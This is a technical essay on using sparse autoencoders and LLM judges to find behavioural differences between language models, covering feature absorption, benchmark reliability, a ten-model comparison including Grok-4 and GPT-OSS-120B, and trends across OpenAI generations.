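One reason for low recall is the way SAEs learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with "S". It fired on most such words, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". Another feature, which detects the word "short", fired instead and also encoded that the word starts with "S". They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

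Absorption reduces total feature activity, which lowers the sparsity penalty during training. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, $u$ and $v$, each of length one. An SAE with a separate feature for each needs both to be active at strength 1 on the word "short", which adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty. If the "short" feature's dictionary column points along $u + v$ instead, that feature can reconstruct the same activation alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$ with no loss of accuracy. The "starts with S" feature then has to stay off, or the SAE would add the "S" direction twice.

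To check that the "short" feature had taken over, Chanin and colleagues switched it off and found that the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the "S" direction from the feature. They found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on three small models, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates the problem because it counts only cases where the main features are completely off and one other feature has clearly taken over. Nobody has reported a rate for Goodfire's SAE, but Jiang and colleagues list absorption among the weaknesses of their method.

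Absorption could even reverse a comparison. In a hypothetical example, model A hedges in 30% of its answers and model B in 20%. The hedge is a medical disclaimer in 20% of A's answers and 5% of B's. If a medical-disclaimer feature has absorbed those cases, the general hedging feature fires on 10% of A's answers and 15% of B's, so B appears to hedge more. Max-pooling makes this less likely, because a second, non-medical hedge anywhere in the answer would still trigger the general feature.

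Absorption is one cause of a broader problem, low sensitivity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures sensitivity without using labels. An LLM reads 15 snippets on which a feature fires, such as sentences that mention watermelons, and writes ten new ones of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets on which it fires.

Tian and colleagues applied this to an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions predicted their firing with a score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Most features with good descriptions are therefore also sensitive. However, they had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, because those features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text around them was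 cut short. The excluded features may well be less sensitive.

Poorly written snippets from the LLM don't seem to have caused the failures. Human annotators rated 79% of a sample of 62 new snippets that had failed to trigger a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples. Tian and colleagues also found that wider SAEs have lower average sensitivity. A wider SAE thus provides more labels to choose from, as in the Gemma tests, but its features are less likely on average to fire when they should.

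Low sensitivity shrinks real differences. If a feature catches a share $s$ of the cases in both models' answers, and the true rates are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the measured gap is

$$s\,(r_A - r_B)$$

With a sensitivity of $s = 0.5$, a true gap of 5 points becomes 2.5 points, and the comparison discards it. Low sensitivity can also create a false difference if the feature detects one model's wording better than the other's. If two models each apologize in 20% of their answers, but the feature catches 80% of one model's apologies and 40% of the other's, the measured rates are 16% and 8%.

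### Doubts about SAEs in general

Some researchers doubt that SAEs find meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was deliberately restricted. In one version, the dictionary columns kept their random starting values. In another, they could move only a limited distance from those values. In a third, the encoder weights, which determine what each feature responds to, stayed random, and training adjusted only the firing thresholds and the dictionary. If the usual tests of SAEs measured real learning, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher than the restricted ones.

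Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with versions whose features were random or stayed close to random starting directions, and the ordinary SAEs often did little or no better. In a test of feature labels, an LLM described a feature from texts on which it fires, and a second LLM used the description to predict whether the feature would fire on other texts, half of which trigger it. Ordinary features scored 0.90 on average, and features kept close to their random starting directions scored 0.88. Another test measured how well a single feature can pick out a concept, such as a profession or a language. SAEs with fully random dictionaries and ordinary SAEs both reached 70% accuracy at one setting. The researchers point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

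Each decoder column could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is far enough to learn a good deal, and the encoder could learn freely, so the result doesn't show that random features are as good as trained ones. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The criticism also matters less for tagging text than for explaining how a model works, because a tag is useful if its label is true of the texts it marks, even if the feature behind it began as a random direction.

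Their other experiment is a bigger concern for model comparisons. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, even though the SAEs' reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type recovered 43%. BatchTopK, the type that Jiang and colleagues believe Goodfire used, was one of the three that did poorly. Real activations are more complicated, but if the same pattern holds for them, an SAE is most likely to lack features for rare behavior.

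The existing benchmarks for choosing a good SAE have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested six measures from SAEBench, the standard set. Scores on two of them, which measure the effect of switching features off, can get worse as an SAE trains, so Chanin recommends abandoning them. The label score is repeatable. Five runs on the same SAE averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and Chanin calculates that two single runs should differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gap of 0.02 that Korznikov and colleagues found is only slightly larger than this minimum, although they used different SAEs.

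The label score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked other measures against artificial data with known features, but the label score can't be checked this way because the data contain no language for an LLM to describe. The label score also couldn't reliably distinguish four closely related SAEs. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that one SAE will tag answers better than another.

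The choice of SAE matters because training can produce quite different dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched their features one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a match as strict if both the encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strict matches was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations about as well as the one trained on 500 million. Some looser matches paired features with unrelated descriptions. The closest match for one feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, was a feature for mathematics, code and formatting.

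These SAEs were trained on different amounts of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much would change if someone repeated the same training run. But Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. Two teams with equally good SAEs could therefore compare the same answers and get different lists of candidate differences. The models may still differ in a property that is missing from one team's list.

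### What the judge can repair

The LLM judge can remove false differences caused by wrong labels or by features that fire on stray tokens. It can also remove those that arise because a feature detects one model's wording better than the other's. In the invented hedging example, the judge would find hedges in 30% of A's answers and 20% of B's, and reject the claim that B hedges more. These corrections depend on the judge applying the hypothesis consistently, which LLM judges don't always do.

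However, the judge can reject a false hypothesis without finding the true one. Suppose a feature labeled "asks the user questions" really fires on polite closing remarks, which model A makes more often than model B. The judge may correctly reject the claim that A asks more questions, but it tests only that claim, so the difference in closing remarks goes unreported. Only the relabeling step can prevent this, because there an LLM sees the marked words and can correct the label. The search benchmark provides some evidence that relabeling helps. When Jiang and colleagues relabeled all the features using texts from two collections, searches improved on texts similar to those collections.

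The judge cannot find a difference that was never proposed as a hypothesis. The SAE may have no feature for the property, as with Croatian in the small Gemma SAE, or absorption and low sensitivity may push a real difference below the cut-off. A trait such as brevity may not show up at any particular word. The list can therefore omit the most important difference even if every verified difference on it is correct.

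A second method can recover some of what an SAE misses. In the search benchmark, the SAE averaged 0.42 on chatbot answers and embeddings averaged 0.37, but merging their rankings raised the score to 0.48. Someone comparing two models could likewise run a second SAE or have an LLM read a sample of the answers.

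## Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro against other leading models

In their largest comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ran two LLM-only methods on the same answers, so it shows both what an SAE finds and what it misses. They collected answers to 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from ten models:

- Grok-4, from xAI
- GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google
- Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic
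- Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta
- DeepSeek R1, from DeepSeek
- Qwen3-235b and Qwen3-235b thinking, from Alibaba

They then compared each of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the other nine models to find traits that set it apart. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes GPT-OSS-120B as an open-weight reasoning model, which means that anyone can download and run it.

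All ten models date from 2025, so the findings may not hold for their successors. In 2026, Kempf and colleagues tested the SAE method against an improved LLM-only method. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead compares the activations of models with different designs, and recommends its technique as a first step whose results other tests must confirm.

### What set each model apart

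The table lists the hypotheses from the SAE method that passed the LLM judge's check. Each gap is the verified difference from the runner-up, the other model that showed the trait most often.

| Target | Trait of the answer | Gap (points) | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help, often in the last line | 46.3 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Asks for more context or details | 45.6 | GPT-5 |
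| Grok-4 | Adds a disclaimer, such as "not a doctor" | 20.4 | Qwen3-235b thinking |
| Grok-4 | Admits to missing the user's meaning | 19.3 | Qwen3-235b thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in a table | 38.1 | Qwen3-235b thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains corrupted or malformed characters | 35.4 | Qwen3-235b thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses mathematical symbols, Greek letters or similar notation | 13.4 | Qwen3-235b thinking |
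| GPT-OSS-120B | Starts with a short, direct answer | 2.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" | 50.9 | Qwen3-235b |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agrees sarcastically or insincerely, especially in role-play | 1.2 | Grok-4 |

The last finding for GPT-OSS-120B (26 answers in a thousand) and the last for Gemini 2.5 Pro (12 in a thousand) are the only ones small enough that chance might explain them.

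The gaps between models don't show how common each trait is. Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with an eager phrase 50.9 percentage points more often than Qwen3-235b, so it must do so in at least 50.9% of its answers. But the gap would be the same if the rates were 55% for Gemini and about 4% for Qwen, or 95% and about 44%. Readers would rarely see the habit in Qwen's answers at the lower rate but would often notice it at the higher one.

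Differences in answer length probably had little effect on the largest gaps. An answer has only one beginning and one end, so a longer answer has no more opportunities to open with "Of course!" or close with an offer of help. Length could matter more for tables, symbols and disclaimers. It might also help explain why Qwen3-235b thinking ranks second in half of the rows, although that model may simply share some traits with Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B.

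The findings also depend on the choice of comparison models. GPT-5 is one of them, so a style shared by OpenAI's models could be obvious to users but not appear as a distinctive trait of GPT-OSS-120B.

### The egg riddle and the figure of 20%

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the findings for Grok-4 with its answer to a badly worded riddle. A carton has six eggs, and two are added. Someone takes one out and eats it. Another spoils, so someone removes it and immediately replaces it. The question is, "How many eggs have left the basket?"

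The carton ends up with $6 + 2 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 7$ eggs, but the riddle never mentioned a basket. If the basket is the carton, two eggs have left it, or seven are left *in* it if that was the intended question. The basket could also be a separate container that supplied the two added eggs and the replacement, in which case three eggs have left it.

Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket and considered two readings, one in which the basket is the carton and one in which the question is about the remaining eggs. Its response ended, "give me more context or clarification and I'll reassess!"

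This answer goes through the possible meanings, which is a useful way to handle an ambiguous question. Its closing request is also useful here, but a model could add a similar request to any answer, even when the question is clear.

Jiang and colleagues present the handling of ambiguity as their main finding about Grok-4. Their summary table lists "Clarifies ambiguities" (+20%) and inviting interaction (+46%) for the model. The 46% is clearly the 46.3-point gap for offers of further help. The 20% is harder to trace, because no hypothesis in the full list describes clarifying ambiguities. The closest in meaning, asking for more context to clarify what the user wants, has a gap of 45.6 points. The nearest numbers are 20.4, for disclaimers about how reliable or subjective the answer is, and 19.3, for admitting to having missed the user's meaning.

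Three of Grok-4's four findings may come from one habit. The hypothesis with the 19.3-point gap describes an answer that "acknowledges failure to meet user expectations", with "not what you meant" as an example phrase. Grok-4 was replying to an opening prompt, so it normally had no earlier mistake to admit. Such phrases more likely come from conditional endings, such as "if that's not what you meant, tell me more". The judge could count an ending like this under all three hypotheses, because it contains an offer of help, a request for context and an acknowledgement of a possible misunderstanding. The gaps for offers of help and requests for context are nearly identical, and GPT-5 is the runner-up in both, which fits this explanation.

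Jiang and colleagues go further in a lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML, describing Grok-4 as surprisingly cautious about ambiguous queries. The measurements can't establish this, because the judge had access only to the answers and couldn't identify which prompts were ambiguous. A direct test would give each model clear and ambiguous versions of the same questions. If Grok-4 asked for context about equally often in both cases, that would indicate a general habit of asking rather than caution about ambiguity.

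### Where the corrupted characters come from

GPT-OSS-120B's answers contain many more corrupted characters than any other model's. The model may have generated them, or a program may have damaged the text afterwards.

The example in the published hypothesis looks like a zero with a curved accent, followed by "0e2". This is probably a misprint of `\u00e2`, a code for the letter "â" in many data formats, because in the typesetting program LaTeX, `\u` puts a curved accent on the next character.

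A stray "â" is a common sign that a program has decoded text wrongly. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for each of 128 basic characters, including unaccented English letters, digits and plain punctuation, and two to four bytes for any other character. Curly quotation marks, long dashes, non-breaking hyphens and narrow spaces each take three bytes, starting with the byte E2. A program that wrongly treats every byte as a separate character turns E2 into "â".

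GPT-OSS-120B does use such punctuation. For example, it wrote "one-on-one" with non-breaking hyphens when answering whether a dolphin would beat a sea turtle. The most likely explanation is that the model wrote valid but unusual characters and some program garbled them. Such a fault could affect all ten models' answers but show up mainly in those from the model that uses the most unusual punctuation. The 35-point gap would then reflect a real difference in punctuation that was described incorrectly.

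The damage may have happened when Jiang and colleagues marked the firing tokens for the LLM that writes the hypotheses. The reader model can split an unusual character across several tokens, and a program that prints those tokens separately will break the character. But the judge checked the answers without these marks, so it could confirm the hypothesis only if the answers themselves were damaged or it misclassified unusual punctuation as damage.

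Models can also produce broken characters themselves. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that this is unavoidable for models whose tokens can be single bytes, because they can write the first byte of a character and then fail to complete it. However, software usually displays an incomplete character as a question mark in a black diamond, not as "â". The software around a model also matters. The paper reports that a tool that forces a model's output to follow a set grammar crashed on all 100 tasks requiring an emoji when it worked character by character, and on none after its developers switched it to bytes.

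At least one developer has reported a similar fault in another OpenAI model. *GPT-4o returning malformed Unicode like \u0000e6 instead of æ*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes Danish text in which the code for "æ" sometimes had two extra zeros. The fault was already there when the text arrived from OpenAI, so the developer's own program hadn't caused it. It's unclear from the post whether the model or OpenAI's software was responsible.

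Because GPT-OSS-120B is open-weight, anyone can run it themselves and inspect the bytes it produces. If the damaged sequences are ordinary punctuation that a program decoded wrongly, the fault lies in the data handling. Whatever the cause, people comparing models would want to know that a third of a model's answers may be damaged before they trust any other result about it.

### Two methods without an SAE

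Jiang and colleagues adapted both LLM-only methods from the part of VibeCheck that proposes differences. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash compares the target's answer with the nine others and lists properties that only the target's answer has. It describes each difference and rates its impact as low, medium or high.

The two methods differ in how they reduce thousands of these descriptions to a short list of hypotheses. The summarizing method divides the descriptions into batches of 100 prompts. An LLM summarizes the main patterns in each batch, roughly estimating how often they occur, and then turns the ten summaries into at most ten hypotheses. The clustering method converts each description into an embedding and groups similar embeddings into ten clusters. An LLM then writes one hypothesis for each cluster, based on the five descriptions nearest its center. The same judge evaluates the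 hypotheses from both methods and from the SAE method.

The next table shows the three methods' verified gaps in percentage points. The matches are approximate because the methods often describe a trait in different words or combine it with others. A dash means the method produced no similar hypothesis that passed the check.

| Target | Trait | SAE | Summarizing | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
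| Grok-4 | Offers further help or asks for context | 46.3 and 45.6 | 17.7 | 46.1 |
| Grok-4 | Adds disclaimers or states its limits | 20.4 | – | 4.2 |
| Grok-4 | Admits to missing the user's meaning | 19.3 | – | – |
| Grok-4 | Uses a conversational tone | – | 4.7 | 17.8 |
| Grok-4 | Comments on its own reasoning or creative process | – | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Grok-4 | Recommends further reading | – | – | 2.8 |
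| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses tables | 38.1 | 7.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains corrupted characters | 35.4 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses technical notation or detail | 13.4 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Includes a summary labeled "TL;DR" or similar | – | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Gives practical, structured advice | – | 4.0 | 20.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Refuses tersely | – | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Starts with a short, direct answer | 2.6 | – | – |
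| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens warmly or eagerly | 50.9 | – | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agrees sarcastically | 1.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Explains with extended analogies | – | 7.6 | – |

Two of the clustering gaps are less certain than the rest because the published list gives "Aligned" as the runner-up for further reading and "Moderate" as the runner-up for warm openings, and neither is one of the ten models.

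The clustering method also found Grok-4's closing invitations and GPT-OSS-120B's tables, with gaps almost as large as the SAE's, so an LLM can detect these patterns without an SAE. The corrupted characters are a better example of what the SAE adds. An LLM asked to compare ten answers may miss a garbled hyphen or leave it out of its response, but an SAE feature fires on it either way.

Both LLM-only methods found two GPT-OSS-120B habits that the SAE missed. The model often adds a "TL;DR" summary, and it refuses requests tersely, often without explanation. The gaps for refusals are small, but a safety tester would probably care more about them than about tables. Goodfire removed features for harmful content, which may have made such refusals harder to detect, and features are also poor at detecting brevity.

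Much of the difference between the methods comes from the wording of their hypotheses. All three identified GPT-OSS-120B's use of tables, but the gaps were 38.1, 34.6 and 7.7 points. The summarizing method's hypothesis required an answer to make extensive use of tables, numbered sections and clear headings. A judge who takes that literally will reject an answer that has one table and no headings. Similarly, the SAE method's "Of course!" is easier to check than the clustering method's "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks".

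Some of the LLM-only hypotheses would confuse any judge. Most of those from clustering use the word "consistently", although the judge sees only one response at a time. One refers to "Model A", but the judge doesn't know which model is which. Better instructions could fix these faults, so the low scores don't show that LLMs are bad at noticing differences.

The first instruction also puts the LLM-only methods at a disadvantage when there are many rivals. Suppose that the target shows a trait in 90% of its answers and each of the nine rivals shows it in 20%, independently of one another. The gap between the target and its closest rival is 70 points. But the LLM is supposed to report the trait only when the target's answer has it and all nine others lack it, which happens on

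$$0.9 \times 0.8^9 \approx 12\%$$

of the prompts. With a single rival, it would happen on $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of them. The SAE method has no such problem, because it counts each model's answers separately and only then compares the totals.

### Verification rate and coverage

Jiang and colleagues score the methods in three ways, one of which is the average gap of a method's hypotheses. This average was higher for the SAE than for either LLM-only method. Among the valid hypotheses for Grok-4, it was 32.9 points for the SAE, 14.7 for clustering and 10.7 for summarizing. For GPT-OSS-120B, the averages were 22.4, 16.6 and 7.1.

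This measure penalizes a method for reporting small differences, even true and important ones. Without its finding about terse refusals, the clustering method's average for GPT-OSS-120B would rise from 16.6 to about 20. The measure also rewards repetition, as when the SAE's average for Grok-4 includes both offers of help and requests for context, which are probably much the same habit.

Another measure is the verification rate, the share of a method's hypotheses with a verified difference above one percentage point. The SAE method had a higher rate than the LLM-only methods for all three targets in the ten-model comparison, and a similar rate when comparing only two sets of answers.

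Jiang and colleagues suggest that the LLM-only methods lose information when they summarize or cluster. Each description applies to one prompt, and hundreds of them are hard to combine into a short sentence that is still specific to the target model. A feature has the same meaning for every answer, so combining the evidence only requires counting. This explanation seems right, but the instruction to report only what all nine other models lack probably also contributes.

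The SAE method also had an advantage in verification rate because it could leave out weak hypotheses. Its LLM could propose fewer than ten and was instructed to use only features it was certain were accurate. The clustering method produces ten groups and therefore ten hypotheses, however few real differences there are. Five of its hypotheses passed for Grok-4, five for GPT-OSS-120B and only one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

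Coverage partly corrects for this. It is the percentage of prompts on which at least one of a method's hypotheses is true of the target model's answer and of no other model's. For example, a prompt counts as covered if Gemini 2.5 Pro is the target and only its answer opens with "Of course!". If Qwen3-235b's answer opens that way too, the prompt counts only when another hypothesis is true of Gemini's answer alone. A method whose only hypothesis is a safe but rare trait will therefore have a perfect verification rate but very low coverage.

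The SAE method had the highest coverage for all three targets in the ten-model comparison. In comparisons of two sets of answers, its coverage was similar to that of the LLM-only methods or slightly lower. However, one very common trait can account for most of a method's coverage. For example, the SAE method could have high coverage for Gemini even if it found only the model's eager openings.

### What the comparisons cost

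Jiang and colleagues also counted the tokens each method used to generate its hypotheses. The first row covers all three targets in the ten-model comparison. The other rows compare a fine-tuned model with the one it came from, and one model with and without an added instruction.

| Comparison | SAE | Summarizing | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets among ten models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
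| Fine-tuned model against original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| With and without an added instruction | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The SAE method used seven to eight times fewer tokens than the LLM-only methods when comparing ten models, but only about two times fewer in the simpler comparisons.

The saving grows with the number of comparisons because the tags can be reused. The reader model processed 2.4 million tokens to tag all ten models' answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used another 1.1 million to write the hypotheses for the three targets. The LLM-only methods had to read all ten models' answers again for each target. *InterpEmbed*, the software Jiang and colleagues released for the method, saves the feature activations to a file so later analyses can skip the tagging.

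If they had made each of the ten models the target in turn, the SAE method would have needed roughly

$$2.4 + 10 \times \frac{1.1}{3} \approx 6.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

and the summarizing method about 84 million, nearly fourteen times as many. To add an eleventh model, they would only have to tag its 1,000 answers, at a cost of about 240,000 tokens, before running the new comparisons.

Token counts are only a rough guide to price. The SAE method needs a model with 70 billion parameters and access to its activations, which ordinary chatbot services don't provide. It also needs an SAE and tens of thousands of labels, which Goodfire had already paid to produce. But tagging only requires the reader model to read, while the LLM-only methods require Gemini to write a description of every difference, and providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads.

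The largest omission is the judge, because the count covers only the tokens used to generate hypotheses. The 2.4 million tokens of tagged text average about 240 per answer. To check ten hypotheses against 10,000 answers, the judge reads each answer ten times, which takes about 24 million tokens for each target and 72 million for all three. That excludes its instructions and the reasoning it writes. With the judge included, the totals would be at least 75 million tokens for the SAE method and 97 million for the summarizing method, so the SAE method would use less than a quarter fewer tokens, instead of one-seventh as many. Someone on a tight budget could have the judge check a random sample of the answers and still confirm gaps as large as those for Grok-4's closing offers or Gemini's eager openings.

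## Five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

The same tags can show how one company's models change over time. Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 general chat prompts to five OpenAI models released from 2023 to 2025: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They tagged the answers and looked for features that became steadily more frequent.

Jiang and colleagues kept only the features whose frequency rose from each model to the next, in order of release. They sorted these by the gap in frequency between GPT-5 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and had an LLM relabel the top 50. An LLM judge then checked the resulting hypotheses against each model's answers.

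This filter excludes some large changes. A feature with frequencies of 10%, 60%, 59%, 61% and 62% fails because of a one-point dip, which sampling noise could easily cause. The filter also removes any feature that became rarer, so if newer models apologize less than GPT-3.5-turbo did, for example, this analysis won't show it.

### Four traits that became more common

Jiang and colleagues report four traits that emerged over the generations:

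- hyphenated compounds with a specific technical or conceptual meaning
- layouts that resemble organized lists
- in-depth explanations that acknowledge trade-offs, conditions or criticisms
- tailored advice, or an offer of further personal help, after the main answer

Each new generation weighed trade-offs more often than the last, but personalized follow-ups began only with GPT-4.1. In a typical follow-up, the model picks out a detail of its answer and invites the user to ask more about it.

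Even GPT-5 often did not offer further help. In the ten-model comparison, Grok-4 made such offers 46.3 percentage points more often, so GPT-5 made them in at most 53.7% of its answers.

The trend in hyphens is the easiest to check. A short program could count the hyphenated words in every answer without an SAE or a judge, as long as it recognized the non-breaking hyphens that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B often uses.

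The finding about trade-offs is harder to credit to the SAE because of how the relabeling worked. For each feature, the LLM saw 20 answers from GPT-5 in which the feature fired and 20 from GPT-3.5-turbo in which it didn't. The two sets therefore differ in every way the models do, not only in the feature. If a feature fires on semicolons, the LLM might still label it "nuanced explanations", because GPT-5's answers are more nuanced throughout. The judge would then confirm the label, since it is true of the answers, but an LLM could have made the same observation from 20 answers by each model without any features. The marks on the firing tokens reduce this risk, and taking both sets from GPT-5 would have reduced it further.

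### How many features would rise by chance

Five different frequencies can come in $5! = 120$ orders, and only one of them rises at every step. If a feature has no trend and its frequencies in the five models are independent of one another, it will therefore pass the filter once in 120 times. Among the 61,521 labeled features, that gives

$$\frac{61{,}521}{120} \approx 513$$

features that rise at every step by luck.

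The true number could be much higher, because successive models from one company probably resemble each other. Suppose each feature's frequency starts at the previous model's value and is equally likely to rise or fall with each release. A feature then rises at all four steps with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, so about 3,800 features would do so by chance. The differences between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5 would be real in this case, but they would come from random drift, and the next model would be as likely to reverse them as to extend them.

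Sorting by the size of the change protects well against sampling noise. Among features whose true firing rate is the same in all five models, noise is greatest for those that fire on half of all answers. Even there, the largest rise among 500 features that rose by chance would be only about 8 points, and the 50 largest changes among tens of thousands of features were probably much bigger. The judge should also filter out rises caused by stray tokens. But neither step can distinguish a lasting trend from drift, since drift produces large differences that a judge will correctly confirm.

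At least one of the four trends seems to have reversed soon afterwards. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit, since updated to cover newer models, that uses an LLM judge to pick which of two answers shows a trait more strongly. A model's score for the trait is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its answer, minus the share in which it picks the other. Relative to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT version of GPT-5 scored 0.42 for structured formatting, while the chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 scored −0.63 and −0.47. These chat versions aren't identical to the model that Jiang and colleagues tested, and structured formatting covers more than lists. Still, anyone extending the trend from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 would probably have predicted that later models would use more structured formatting.

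### Longer answers as a rival explanation

Longer answers trigger more features, so if answers grew longer with each generation, most features would rise at every step. Sorting wouldn't remove these features, because their rises could be large.

Findeis and colleagues' scores suggest that answers got somewhat wordier towards the end of the period. GPT-5's chat version scored 0.23 for verbosity relative to GPT-4o, but the score fell to −0.85 for GPT-5.1's chat version. Tagging that model's answers to the same 1,000 prompts would show which traits became rarer as answers got shorter. If hyphenated compounds and trade-offs remained as common as before, length would be a poor explanation for their earlier rise.

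Length is least likely to explain the follow-up offers, which usually come only once per answer. It could more easily explain the lists, hyphenated compounds and trade-offs. These features may also make answers longer, since weighing two options takes more words than just recommending the first.

### Role-play and personified objects

The four trends describe answers to all prompts combined. Jiang and colleagues also looked for changes tied to particular kinds of prompts. They tagged both the prompts and the answers, then searched for pairs of one prompt feature and one answer feature that were increasingly likely to occur together.

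Their measure was normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two features occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Let $P(i)$ be the share of prompts with feature $i$ on, $P(j)$ the share of answers with feature $j$ on, and $P(i,j)$ the share of prompts that have feature $i$ and receive an answer with feature $j$. Then

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

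If the features are unrelated, the fraction inside the logarithm in the numerator is 1 and NPMI is 0. Dividing by $-\ln P(i,j)$ makes the scale run from −1 for features that never occur together to 1 for features that always do.

In an invented example, a role-play feature is on in 40 of 1,000 prompts, and a poetic-language feature is on in 25 of the 1,000 answers. If the two features were independent, we would expect one role-play prompt to get a poetic answer. If 10 do, the features occur together ten times as often as expected, and NPMI is $\ln 10 / \ln 100 = 0.5$.

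Jiang and colleagues kept pairs whose NPMI rose from each model to the next. They also required an NPMI above 0.5 and features that were on in more than 1% of texts. About 70 of more than four billion possible pairs passed. They sorted these by how much NPMI grew from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5 and chose one "largely out of interest".

The prompt feature in this pair was about maintaining a character's voice in role-play. The answer feature was labeled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". After looking at the texts, an LLM relabeled it as personifying objects and settings by describing their light, sound or motion as if they acted on their own. This suggested that later models personify objects more when a user asks them to play a character.

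A pair needs very little evidence to get this far. If each feature is on in 11 of 1,000 texts, three shared cases are enough to push NPMI above 0.5. In an earlier post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Jiang and colleagues also warn that many candidate pairs come from poor labels or from a single token that triggers both features, so people have to inspect them. A shared token is less of a risk when one feature comes from the prompt and the other from the answer, but the change of label in this case shows that the first label can be very inaccurate.

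Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on new prompts. GPT-4o wrote 185 role-play prompts, all five models answered them, and a judge checked each answer for personified objects. Personification became more common over the generations, and GPT-5 personified objects in almost every answer. This is better evidence than the judge provided for the four general trends, because the hypothesis didn't come from the new prompts. For the same reason, it doesn't matter much that they picked this pair out of interest, but the result isn't evidence for the other pairs on the list.

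It is less certain that role-play has anything to do with the change. The test included no other kinds of prompts, so a model that had started to personify objects in all its writing would have passed too. The rise in NPMI isn't enough to show a link to role-play either, because NPMI can rise when a feature becomes more common on every kind of prompt. Suppose that in the invented example the next model is twice as likely to use poetic language on every kind of prompt, perhaps because its answers are longer. The feature is now on in 50 answers, 20 of them to role-play prompts. That is still ten times the chance rate, but NPMI has risen to $\ln 10 / \ln 50 \approx 0.59$. To find out whether role-play matters, someone could ask the same five models for travel writing or short stories without a character to play.

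The test also made personification easy to find. The instructions to GPT-4o called for immersive storytelling and first-person narration, with some fantastical situations. A long story of that kind might count as containing personification because of a single line about lanterns throwing their light across a harbor. Counting such phrases per hundred words would show whether GPT-5 personifies objects more often or just writes longer stories.

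### Trends and intentions

Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI may or may not have intended these changes. The spread of "goblin" through ChatGPT is a good reason for caution, since it looked like a steady trend and nobody had wanted it. OpenAI describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain an odd word. Later training reuses those answers as examples, which makes the word more common still. GPT-5.5 never had the "Nerdy" personality that started the habit, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its training examples contained many uses of both words. A loop like this could make a feature more common in each successive model.

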